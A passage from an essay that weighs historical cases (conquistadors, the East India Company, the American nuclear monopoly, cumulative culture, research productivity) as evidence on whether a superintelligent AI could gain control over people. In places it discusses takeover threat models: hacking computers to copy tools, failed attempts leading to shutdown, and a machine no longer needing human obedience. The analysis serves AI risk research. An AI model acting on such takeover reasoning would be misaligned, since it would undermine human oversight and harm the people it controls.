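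Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, disputes the picture of a handful of Spaniards bringing down great empires. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reprints a passage in which he credits disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel swords. Guns mattered little, because they were scarce and slow to load, and the powder got wet. Steel swords were longer and tougher than the Aztecs' obsidian blades, so a Spaniard could fight for hours with only light wounds. That kept the Spaniards alive until their allies could rescue them. Restall thinks that if any one of the three had been missing, the expeditions would very probably have failed.

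The allies' share is easy to underestimate. On Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and says that historians have spent centuries asking a misleading question, how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. One of these historians, Stefan Rinke, describes the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamerican states. The Tlaxcalans joined because the Spaniards were useful to them against an old enemy. (William Prescott, the nineteenth-century historian whose influence Dyck wants to get rid of, wrote the book that Kokotajlo used to check his predictions.)

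Kokotajlo can accept all this, since winning allies is a large part of what he means by diplomacy. His harder question is why the Spaniards ended up in power instead of the Tlaxcalans. This was partly because more Spaniards kept arriving by sea while new epidemics kept killing Indigenous people, and no Tlaxcalan army could threaten Spain. Restall stresses that the conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. Kokotajlo answers that the invaders don't need complete control, because people have lost once they no longer have a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive.

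Kokotajlo also writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, whereas Restall says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Pedro de Alvarado, for example, tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534, but he lost many of his followers in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival had got there first. Even if most expeditions failed, Spain could keep sending more because nobody it attacked could strike back at Seville. A machine that tried to take over and failed might not get a second chance, because people could shut it down or change how they guarded the next one.

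The size of the technical lead is also disputed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), by the military historian Bret Devereaux, puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe and Asia. He thinks horses, metal weapons, ships and disciplined formations would each have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage, and that a Roman legion could have had most of the same success if it could have got there. If he is right, Mexico and Peru are examples of a huge lead bringing control, and we can learn little from them about small leads.

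### Ports, forests and fevers

That leaves Albuquerque as the main example of a small lead, but his lead at sea was large. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) say that heavy guns on sailing ships played a limited role in the Americas but a critical one in Europe's military successes elsewhere. Devereaux calls Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, where local shipbuilders used different methods. The Portuguese used these warships to make merchants buy passes, but on land they held little besides ports.

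The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and above all by deferring to powerful Asian and African rulers. Those rulers mostly cared about land, so they could tolerate foreigners who wanted the sea. When the Portuguese tried to conquer territory, they often failed. Philobiblon's *Notes from Empires of the Weak*, which summarises Sharman's book, describes how soldiers from the kingdom of Kandy in Ceylon, armed with bows and spears, avoided open battle, attacked supply lines in the forest, and destroyed Portuguese armies in 1594, 1630 and 1638, killing the commander each time. Asian Review of Books' *Empires of the Weak* adds that the Omanis took Mombasa in 1698, although the Portuguese had built a European-style fortress there.

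Sharman's account fits the eighteenth century less well. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, a private firm, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a deal with the opposing commander, Mir Jafar, who kept much of the army out of the fight. The company then collected Bengal's taxes and hired more Indian soldiers with the money. By 1900 about a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million Indians, with an army that was about two-thirds Indian. This is probably the clearest case of a few people controlling many for a long time. British rule depended on ships, guns and money, but also on millions of Indians who worked for the government or put up with it, and it ended when enough of them refused to do either.

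In *Power over Peoples*, Headrick asks why the weapons and methods that worked in Mexico and Peru failed in Chile and Africa. In southern Chile, the Mapuche had no emperor to capture. They learned to ride captured horses, used long pikes against cavalry and killed two Spanish governors. By 1604 they had driven the Spaniards out of every mainland town south of the Biobío River, and they kept most of that land until the 1880s. In Africa, disease weakened the invaders. Francisco Barreto left Lisbon in 1569 with about a thousand men to seize the gold mines inland from Mozambique. Fever killed most of those who went up the Zambezi, and a disease carried by tsetse flies killed their horses.

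Better medicine later made expeditions less deadly. In 1832 a British expedition took steamships up the Niger with 48 Europeans, and only 9 came back. In 1854 William Baikie took another steamer up the river, gave his crew quinine every day and lost nobody to fever. According to a review in Connections, Headrick counts steam power, medicine and new weapons as "necessary but not sufficient" for the nineteenth-century empires.

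At Omdurman in 1898, Anglo-Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. But two years earlier, an Ethiopian army had destroyed an Italian one at Adwa. Many of the Ethiopian soldiers carried modern rifles that their emperor had bought or received from Europeans. Headrick continues the history to Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States could destroy almost anything its aircraft found but could not make the population accept a government.

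The cases suggest that a technical lead brings control most easily where the loser already has a central government. Pizarro could give orders to millions because they were used to obeying one man, but nobody could do that to the Mapuche. This somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to spread defences across society, though a modern country looks more like the Inca empire than like southern Chile, because everyone depends on a few banks, power grids and mobile networks.

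### From a street corner to Hiroshima

Nuclear weapons are a better test than muskets of what a discovery can do for its owner, because the lead they gave was enormous and began with an idea.

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read in *The Times* that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard, and while crossing a London street he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself and grow. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and he couldn't raise the money to test them all.

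Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons that same year and almost certainly split some of its atoms without noticing. They thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but neither she nor anyone else followed up the suggestion. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out within days that the nucleus had split. By March 1939 Szilard and others had shown that fission releases extra neutrons.

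A better thinker could probably have saved four of those years by taking Noddack seriously in 1934 and repeating Fermi's experiment with a chemist's help. The years after 1939 would have been much harder to shorten by thinking alone.

A uranium bomb needs a large amount of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. One method turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumps it through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move slightly faster and get through slightly more often. Each stage can raise the ratio of light to heavy uranium by a factor of at most

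√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

where 352 and 349 are the weights of the two kinds of molecule. Going from 0.7 to 90 per cent means multiplying the ratio by about 1,240. The number of stages is therefore at least ln(1,240)/ln(1.0043), or about 1,700, one after another.

That is why the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time. More than 80 per cent of it went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent. In mid-1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, and perhaps half a million worked on it at some point.

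Better engineering could have lowered the price. The project tried spinning the gas in centrifuges but gave up when the machines kept failing. In the 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian captured by the Soviet Union, helped develop a simpler centrifuge. Its descendants use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the porous barriers needed. A superintelligence in 1942 might have found that design in time. It would still have needed a factory, but a much smaller one. Finding cheaper methods like this is the most serious way intelligence could let many people afford a weapon that once only a great power could.

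### Four years alone

From August 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, which AI Impacts counts among the largest technological leaps on record. If a technical lead reliably brought control over people, the United States should have gained that control then.

The atomic bomb helped bring about one surrender. Japan gave in days after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and an American general governed the country until 1951. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union declared war in the same week and an American blockade and conventional bombing had already ruined the Japanese economy.

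The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. Stalin rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power across Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these could not carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have launched one. It did not give the United States control of any other state's policy.

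One explanation is that there were too few bombs. The United States had 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. They were stored as parts, and a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

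Others stress American restraint. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell for a time, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had an atomic bomb. President Truman never made that threat. The deaths of women and children in Japan had horrified him, and a threat he was unwilling to carry out would have had little effect. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and victory would have left the United States governing a ruined country of nearly 200 million people.

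The monopoly also ended quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. Soviet physicists were good, and Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, which was that a bomb was possible.

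These explanations have different implications for an AI with a lead. If the shortage of bombs was decisive, an AI that needed a new kind of weapon would also face years of construction, but one that broke into computers could copy its tools with almost no effort. If restraint was decisive, the American monopoly is hardly evidence about a hostile AI or a ruthless owner, because neither would share Truman's reasons for holding back. If rapid copying by rivals was decisive, a lead matters only if its owner can use it before others catch up. Four years was too short for a government that had to build bombs by hand and argue with Congress, but it might be ample for a system that planned thousands of times faster.

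The Harmon committee's finding would hold even with more bombs and less restraint, because being able to destroy a country doesn't make an attacker able to run it. A human conqueror wants living subjects who pay taxes and grow food, so he would defeat his purpose by destroying everything. A machine that still depended on people to run power stations and make chips would be in the same position. A machine that could do without people would not need their obedience, and the history of conquest can't show what would happen then, because every human conqueror has needed people.

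### Why don't the cleverest people rule?

Szilard had thought of the chain reaction, but he had almost no say in how the government used it. In July 1945 he and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to drop the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms. The petition never reached the president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had wanted to lock Szilard up as a security risk.

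The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is normal. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as success at reaching one's goals, because Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. He argues that power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get many people to work with you. Stalin's career supports this argument. As the party's general secretary from 1922, Stalin decided who got which job, and he drove out Leon Trotsky, a far better writer and speaker.

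Swedish records allow a more careful test, because for decades the army gave nearly every young man an intelligence test and an interview with a psychologist. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) matched the results for more than a million men with their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height combined. That combination is good but not rare, since for every large-company chief executive there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than the median one and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study.

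Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) used the same tests in *Who Becomes a Politician?*. Elected politicians scored above the population they represented, and the higher the office, the higher the scores. They also scored above their own brothers, so family background can't explain the whole difference. But Barak and Edelman pointed out that doctors score higher than politicians. On the cognitive test, which used a nine-point scale with an average of 5, doctors scored above 7 and members of parliament a little above 6.

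So ability helps people gain power, but only moderately. The absence of geniuses from high office is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because there are so few geniuses. Sweden has about 10 million people and 349 seats in parliament. Suppose that someone in the cleverest thousandth of the population were ten times as likely as the average person to win a seat. There are 10,000 such people, so they would hold

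10,000 × 10 × 349/10,000,000 ≈ 3.5 seats

or 1 per cent of the total. An observer would see a parliament almost without geniuses, even though being one multiplied a person's chances by ten.

People who expect much from superintelligence make a further reply, that differences among humans are tiny beside the ones at issue. A narrow range can hide a strong effect. Height says little about which professional basketball players score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it matters a great deal to whether a person could become one. If a trait has correlation r with success across a wide range, and a group has only a fraction u of the full spread in that trait, then under standard assumptions the correlation within the group is

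r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.2, this comes to about 0.26. So intelligence and power could correlate modestly among Swedes but very strongly over a range five times as wide.

It is also compatible with a weak one. The formula assumes that the trait has the same effect outside the measured range, which is what the two sides disagree about. Extra intelligence might stop helping once a person is clever enough to run a ministry, if what he still lacks is other people's trust.

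A reader of Patel's essay replied that someone could train one machine to have both a physicist's grasp of ideas and a politician's feel for people, and then run thousands of copies that work together. Patel doesn't deny that a digital mind could have a politician's skills, but he doubts that present methods produce them, since companies train their systems on tasks such as programming. He expects automated firms to beat human ones through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone.

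His own example is Richard Trevithick, who built the first high-pressure steam engines to haul loads on rails. Trevithick died poor, but Britain had many people like him and acquired a global empire, so their cleverness did more for the country than it did for him. If the same holds for machines, whoever owns many very capable ones could gain a great deal of power, even if no single machine could win power on its own.

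## How does machine intelligence differ from what made past technology powerful?

Trevithick's engines depended on miners, ironmasters and a century of other people's experiments with steam. Nearly every invention in the history of technology has depended on other people's work in this way. The historical record therefore shows what whole societies achieved over generations, with brains that hardly changed. No mind far better than all the others ever worked on these problems, so the record can't show directly what a superintelligence would have achieved.

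### Humans and chimpanzees

People usually fill this gap by comparing humans with chimpanzees, which takes the argument back much further than any invention. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same basic plan, but ours are about three times as large, and humans now decide whether there will be any wild chimpanzees in a hundred years. The argument is that if a larger brain gave us this much power over chimpanzees, a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above them could decide our future in the same way.

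David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI, thinks humans became powerful too recently for changes in the brain to explain it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes a passage from his book *Better without AI*, which says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman adds that technologies that brought great power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from better brains. He overstates the first point, because people used fire, hunted mammoths and settled every continent except Antarctica long before anyone farmed. But he is right that most of our present power came too recently to be explained by changes in the brain.

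The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that what grew was cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people build up over generations and that no one person could invent alone. One of his examples, from a lecture (Henrich (2016)), is Robert Burke and William Wills's expedition to cross Australia, which set out in 1860. On the way back they ran short of food in country where Aboriginal people had lived for tens of thousands of years. They couldn't hunt well or make traps and fishing hooks, so they ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Local people made it safe by grinding, leaching and heating it. The explorers didn't know the whole procedure, and both died in 1861, lacking skills that Henrich says "any local adolescent" had.

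Knowledge can also disappear while brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the Inughuit of north-west Greenland, including those who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors had neither for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

Henrich also compares humans with other apes. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports that chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers in tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, cause and effect, and quantity. They fall far behind only in learning by watching others. But Henrich points out that humans get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and twenty-five, while apes do not. He credits culture for much of this improvement, though the tests can't show how much of it comes from the brain's own development.

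Culture also needs minds that can learn it and pass it on. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast cracked nuts with stones at least 4,300 years ago, and they still do it in much the same way. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* discusses evidence that chimpanzees have built up a few techniques in stages, such as ways of getting honey from underground nests, but these are minimal compared with ours. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that brains and culture grew together. Our ancestors gained about 56 billion neurons over some two million years, and natural selection favoured the larger brains mainly because they helped people learn from one another.

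We therefore can't use the human example to separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of culture. It does show that a change in brains can matter enormously if it allows a species to start accumulating knowledge. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that such a change can happen only once, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and a machine could only do it faster. But greater speed might be enough to give a machine a large advantage. The Spaniards and the Incas both accumulated knowledge, but the Spaniards' head start in weapons and ships made them much more powerful.

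Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the recent growth of culture. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human science, but humans can use physics and the theory of computation to understand any future intelligence, at least in general terms. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence would baffle us as much as we baffle chimpanzees. It is less reassuring about safety, because a person can know that a chess program obeys the laws of physics and still lose to it.

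### A wheel that improved by itself

If technology can improve without anyone understanding it, greater intelligence may matter less than a long series of attempts. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether technology can improve this way, using a wheel that rolled down a metre of sloping track. Participants could set a weight at any of 12 positions on each of the wheel's four spokes, which allowed 20,736 designs. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and off-centre weights can give it a quicker start.

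The researchers arranged 70 students in France into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two wheel designs and their speeds. On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged about 124 metres per hour and the fifth students about 146, close to the maximum of about 154. Each student also judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth students 4.5, so the wheels had improved but the students' understanding apparently had not.

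In another 14 chains, each student could also write a theory for the next student, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about it but less about the other, because they mostly tried designs that fitted the theory.

A group in Lyon led by François Osiurak suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. Every question had offered "no difference" as an answer, which was always wrong, so anyone who chose it as a guess would lose marks. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that when the group built its own wheel and removed that option, understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel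 experiment*. The wheels improved as before. The written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the multiple-choice test were not related to either theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the multiple-choice test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

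The experiment is good evidence that a chain of people can improve a design none of them fully understands, but poor evidence that understanding plays no part. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes one critic, Morin, who points out that learners "do not tinker at random". The students avoided designs that were bad in both respects.

The wheel also shows where a better mind would have an advantage. A physicist who knew both factors could probably have come close to the best design on the first or second try, without a chain. But nobody had a comparable theory of bread, bows or catalysts when people first improved them, and nobody has one now for many materials and medicines.

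### Discoveries that several people made

People often invent or discover the same thing independently. *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* gives the examples of Alexander Graham Bell, who filed his telephone patent just before Elisha Gray, and of Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and 17 had four.

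Henrich and Muthukrishna take such cases as evidence that individual genius matters less than the ideas already in circulation. On this view, somebody will combine the necessary ideas once they are available, so an exceptional mind brings a discovery forward by only a few years.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a model that suggests something different. Imagine 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. The expected number of apples that exactly k people grasp is about

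1,000 · e^(−1) / k!

which gives 184 apples for two people, 61 for three and 15 for four. These figures are close to Merton's. But the same formula leaves 368 apples that nobody touches. If discovery works like this, frequent coincidences go together with a great many missed opportunities, and a mind that could see the apples would have plenty to pick. The match is only suggestive, because Merton's list was not a random sample and some discoveries are much easier than others.

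Two people can also make a discovery at about the same time, ahead of everyone else, but long after it could have been made. The arithmetic behind the scheme for agreeing on a secret key had been available since 1801, but Malcolm Williamson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found the scheme only in 1974, and Diffie and Hellman published it two years later.

Merton thought that genius was real. He and Elinor Barber looked through about 400 papers and addresses by William Thomson, the physicist who worked on the Atlantic cable, and found that some 30 other scientists had together made at least 32 of the same discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many less gifted people. A machine that did the work of many geniuses would therefore have a precedent in history, though on a smaller scale.

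### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts study of technological leaps, uses cumulative culture to object to the case for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence. A machine as clever as one human could therefore be expected to achieve about as much alone as Alice did, which Grace describes as "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

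Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman machine to produce slightly superhuman weapons are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. If 100,000 people work for several years to build a new weapon, a machine a little smarter than one of them would need to be about 100,000 times more productive to match them. The mathematician John von Neumann was one of the cleverest people alive when he joined the Manhattan Project, but he could not have completed it quickly by himself. Grace expects such a machine to take part in the economy, as people do, and earn wages for its owners instead of building a private stock of technology.

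This is a strong objection to stories in which one system at about the human level takes over the world from a laptop. It is much weaker against a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. She doubts that AI systems with a combined capability slightly above von Neumann's could take over, but thinks systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that machines will be better than people at using humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. So even if human power came from culture, machines may be better at culture too.

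### A machine may be a society

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. The table's right-hand column gives the human limitation each advantage would remove.

| A machine can | People |
|---|---|
| Take in several books within seconds | Spend years at school |
| Think faster, or along more lines at once, on more chips | Have brains that run at a fixed speed |
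| Memorise large parts of the internet | Hold a few things in mind and look up the rest |
| Move to a different computer | Die, and take unrecorded skills with them |
| Make exact copies of itself, including what it has learned | Need twenty years or more to train each expert |
| Share experience directly with its copies | Teach and write, and lose detail each time |

At the growth rates they assume, the world's effective computing power would rise ten-billion-fold in a decade. For each copy of an AI system that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people on Earth. (More capable systems might each need far more computing, which would reduce the number.)

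A model that Henrich published in 2004 helps to show which of these advantages matters most. Suppose that each generation has N learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and a lucky or inventive learner occasionally does better than the model. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β · (0.577 + ln N)

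If α is 7 times β, the skill improves only in groups of more than about 600 people. In a smaller group, people forget more than they invent, as may have happened to the Inughuit. A machine that passes on its skills exactly has an α of zero, so it keeps every improvement, however few copies there are. With α at zero, going from a thousand learners to a million only about doubles the rate of improvement, because ln N grows slowly. The model is very simple, and critics have argued that the tools of real hunter-gatherers depend more on climate than on numbers. But it suggests that perfect copying could matter at least as much as having millions of copies.

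Copies can also be too similar. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that groups whose members are too closely connected can invent more slowly, because everyone adopts an early solution before a better one can develop. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but after Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, electric cars almost vanished from American roads for a century. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that large leaps usually come from luck and from new combinations of existing ideas, and that both are more likely among people who think differently from one another. A million copies of one system might all make the same mistake. Their owner could train some of them differently, but sharing between copies would then be harder.

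These advantages seriously weaken the objection from culture, since one machine could have many of the strengths of a civilisation. The machine would still have to observe the world, because its copies can share a measurement only after one of them has made it.

### Tools wait for someone to use them

Discoveries and tools have always gone unused until people with time, money and interest worked on them, as happened with penicillin and Maxwell's equations. An AI agent can look for uses itself and act on them, which could remove much of the delay caused by neglect.

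Grace doubts that the difference between agents and tools is so large. People with good tools can do most of what an agent can, and she thinks the remaining gap matters most for quick tasks. Someone who multiplies well in their head may find cheaper groceries, but has little advantage when buying a house, because anyone will use a calculator for that. She also expects customers to prefer systems that carry out a role predictably over ones that look for strange new ways to reach a goal. People may choose a less capable system because they trust it more.

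She wrote this in 2022, when she could still imagine that companies would mostly want tools rather than agents. Companies have since used agents widely, for tasks such as searching for flaws in Linux. Her point about large, slow decisions has held up better, since a government that takes a month to choose a policy has time to consult tools.

Her most interesting objection is that the usual argument for AI risk seems to imply that corporations should already have destroyed us, since they pursue goals, command far more thinking than any individual and don't share all of humanity's values. The East India Company complicates this, because it did conquer Bengal and much of the rest of India. But it was made up of people and depended on Parliament, which took away its powers in 1858. Employees who could refuse orders were one of the main restraints on powerful organisations in the past, and a corporation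 of machines might not have any.

### It would not start in the Stone Age

Alice had to begin with sticks and stones, and Bosch had to invent a vessel that could hold hot hydrogen. A superintelligence could read how Bosch did it and order one from a supplier. Because so much slow work is already done, rapid effects are much more plausible than the early history of any industry would suggest. Conversely, a participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that even if someone in 1950 had the computers and programs to train a modern language model, it might not have been able to do much, because there was no internet for it to learn from.

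Not everything people know is on the internet, however. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None had succeeded using written instructions alone. Each team that got one working had been in contact with people who had already built one. Grace adds that a factory contains knowledge that even its owner may not be able to state. Machines could learn such things by taking part in the work, but only if people let them.

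The existing suppliers, power stations and chip factories that would save a superintelligence decades belong to companies and governments, which can refuse to sell. Relying on them would let it build things more quickly but would also make it dependent on others, at least until it had factories of its own.

### Everyday physics holds fewer secrets

In 1800 nobody knew that radio waves, electrons or atomic nuclei existed. Today physicists have a theory that accounts for how the particles in every rock, cell and machine behave, and the physicist Sean Carroll argues that its laws are complete for everyday life. If an unknown particle affected ordinary atoms strongly enough to matter, physicists should be able to produce it by smashing ordinary particles together. They have searched thoroughly at the relevant energies and found none. Anything still missing must be too weak, too short-lived or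 too hard to make to have much effect on daily life.

Such claims have a poor record. Albert Michelson said in 1894 that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year. Carroll's claim is narrower, though, and is supported by much better experiments. For example, it leaves open what dark matter is made of, because dark matter passes through us without any noticeable effect.

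If he is right, we should expect fewer surprises like fission, which depended on a force unknown in 1800. This lowers the chance that a superintelligence would find a wholly new source of energy. But it does little to rule out new materials, drugs and machines, because the known laws have many consequences that nobody has worked out. The ceramic superconductors discovered in 1986, for example, obeyed the same quantum mechanics physicists had used for sixty years.

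Some fields may also be close to their best already, leaving little for a superintelligence to improve. Grace's example is the fork, which she thinks is about 95 per cent as good as it could be.

### Are discoveries getting harder?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

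The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat. Growth per unit of effort had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every fourteen years.

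This suggests that people have already made the easiest discoveries and that a superintelligence would start with the hard ones. But the measure is demanding because it counts percentage gains. Doubling the transistors on Intel's first processor meant adding about 2,300, while doubling them now means adding billions. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

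In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked American firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. Productivity still rose at firms whose patenting grew faster, but average growth fell after the researchers accounted for patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents vary enormously in value, so counting them can't show whether important ideas have become scarcer. But if Fort and her colleagues are right, a machine might produce far more inventions without adding much to growth, much as programmers now write far more code without releasing many more programs.

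Part of the decline may come from human limitations that a machine wouldn't share. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones, the economist who modelled research bottlenecks. He found that inventors get their first patents later in life and work in larger teams than they used to, and he thinks this is because they have more to learn before they can add anything new. A system that could load everything its predecessor knew would avoid most of that delay.

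The effort that AI adds could also outweigh the decline in research productivity, since a halving every fourteen years is far slower than a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. But productivity doesn't fall at a fixed rate, and Bloom and his colleagues suspect that it fell so quickly in chips because chip research grew so quickly. A huge number of machine researchers might use up the next set of discoveries just as fast, and Grace describes a possible "brief golden age of science" that ends this way.

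### Everyone else improves too

People facing a superintelligence would have AI systems of their own, whereas Cortés's opponents had no steel swords and couldn't get many before the war was over. Grace calls human ability a "moving target" for this reason. An AI artist of 2022 would have been much faster than a human of 2015, but hardly faster than a human of 2022 who had AI tools. Genewein and colleagues tied their definition of superintelligence to the technology of a fixed year because of this problem.

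Recent AI discoveries also look much like Merton's cases. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the proof about the permanent and the weaknesses in cryptography. If the leading companies keep making the same discoveries at nearly the same time, none of them will easily build a large lead. A lead of a few weeks could still be long enough to attack computers, though it would be far too short to build a new kind of factory.

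People may fall behind AI systems even if those systems are closely matched. One of Grace's readers argued that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI, and the person will become a "third wheel". Chess offers some support for this. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament for teams of humans and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. People may keep a role in politics and business for longer because they own things and make the laws, though these advantages don't come from greater ability.

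### Which uses of history survive these differences?

A past delay is a good guide to the future when its cause would also slow a machine intelligence. Hot hydrogen would have ruined Bosch's steel tubes whoever had designed them. Past evidence of how long materials take to fail, animals to age or concrete to set therefore remains useful, unless a better design avoids the process. But David Hughes's long silence about radio came from discouragement, and adding a similar delay to a forecast for machine intelligence would be a mistake.

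Averages across many inventions are harder to apply to machine intelligence, because they mix these causes together. How often leaps occur, the usual gap between a theory and its use, and the fall in research productivity all come from a time when every researcher was human, slow to train and impossible to copy. A forecaster has to adjust these figures, but the historical record doesn't show by how much.

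History can still refute general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough. Fission showed that experts cannot always recognise what is impossible, and the American nuclear monopoly showed that a technical lead does not always bring control. Neither example depends on whether humans or machines did the thinking.

History alone cannot support either the argument from chimpanzees to superintelligence or the argument from Alice to weak AI. The first depends on extra intelligence bringing another jump like ours, and the second on a machine being as alone as Alice was. Researchers could test part of this by giving one group of AI agents a shared memory, making another group start afresh each time, and comparing how quickly each improves at a task nobody has solved before.
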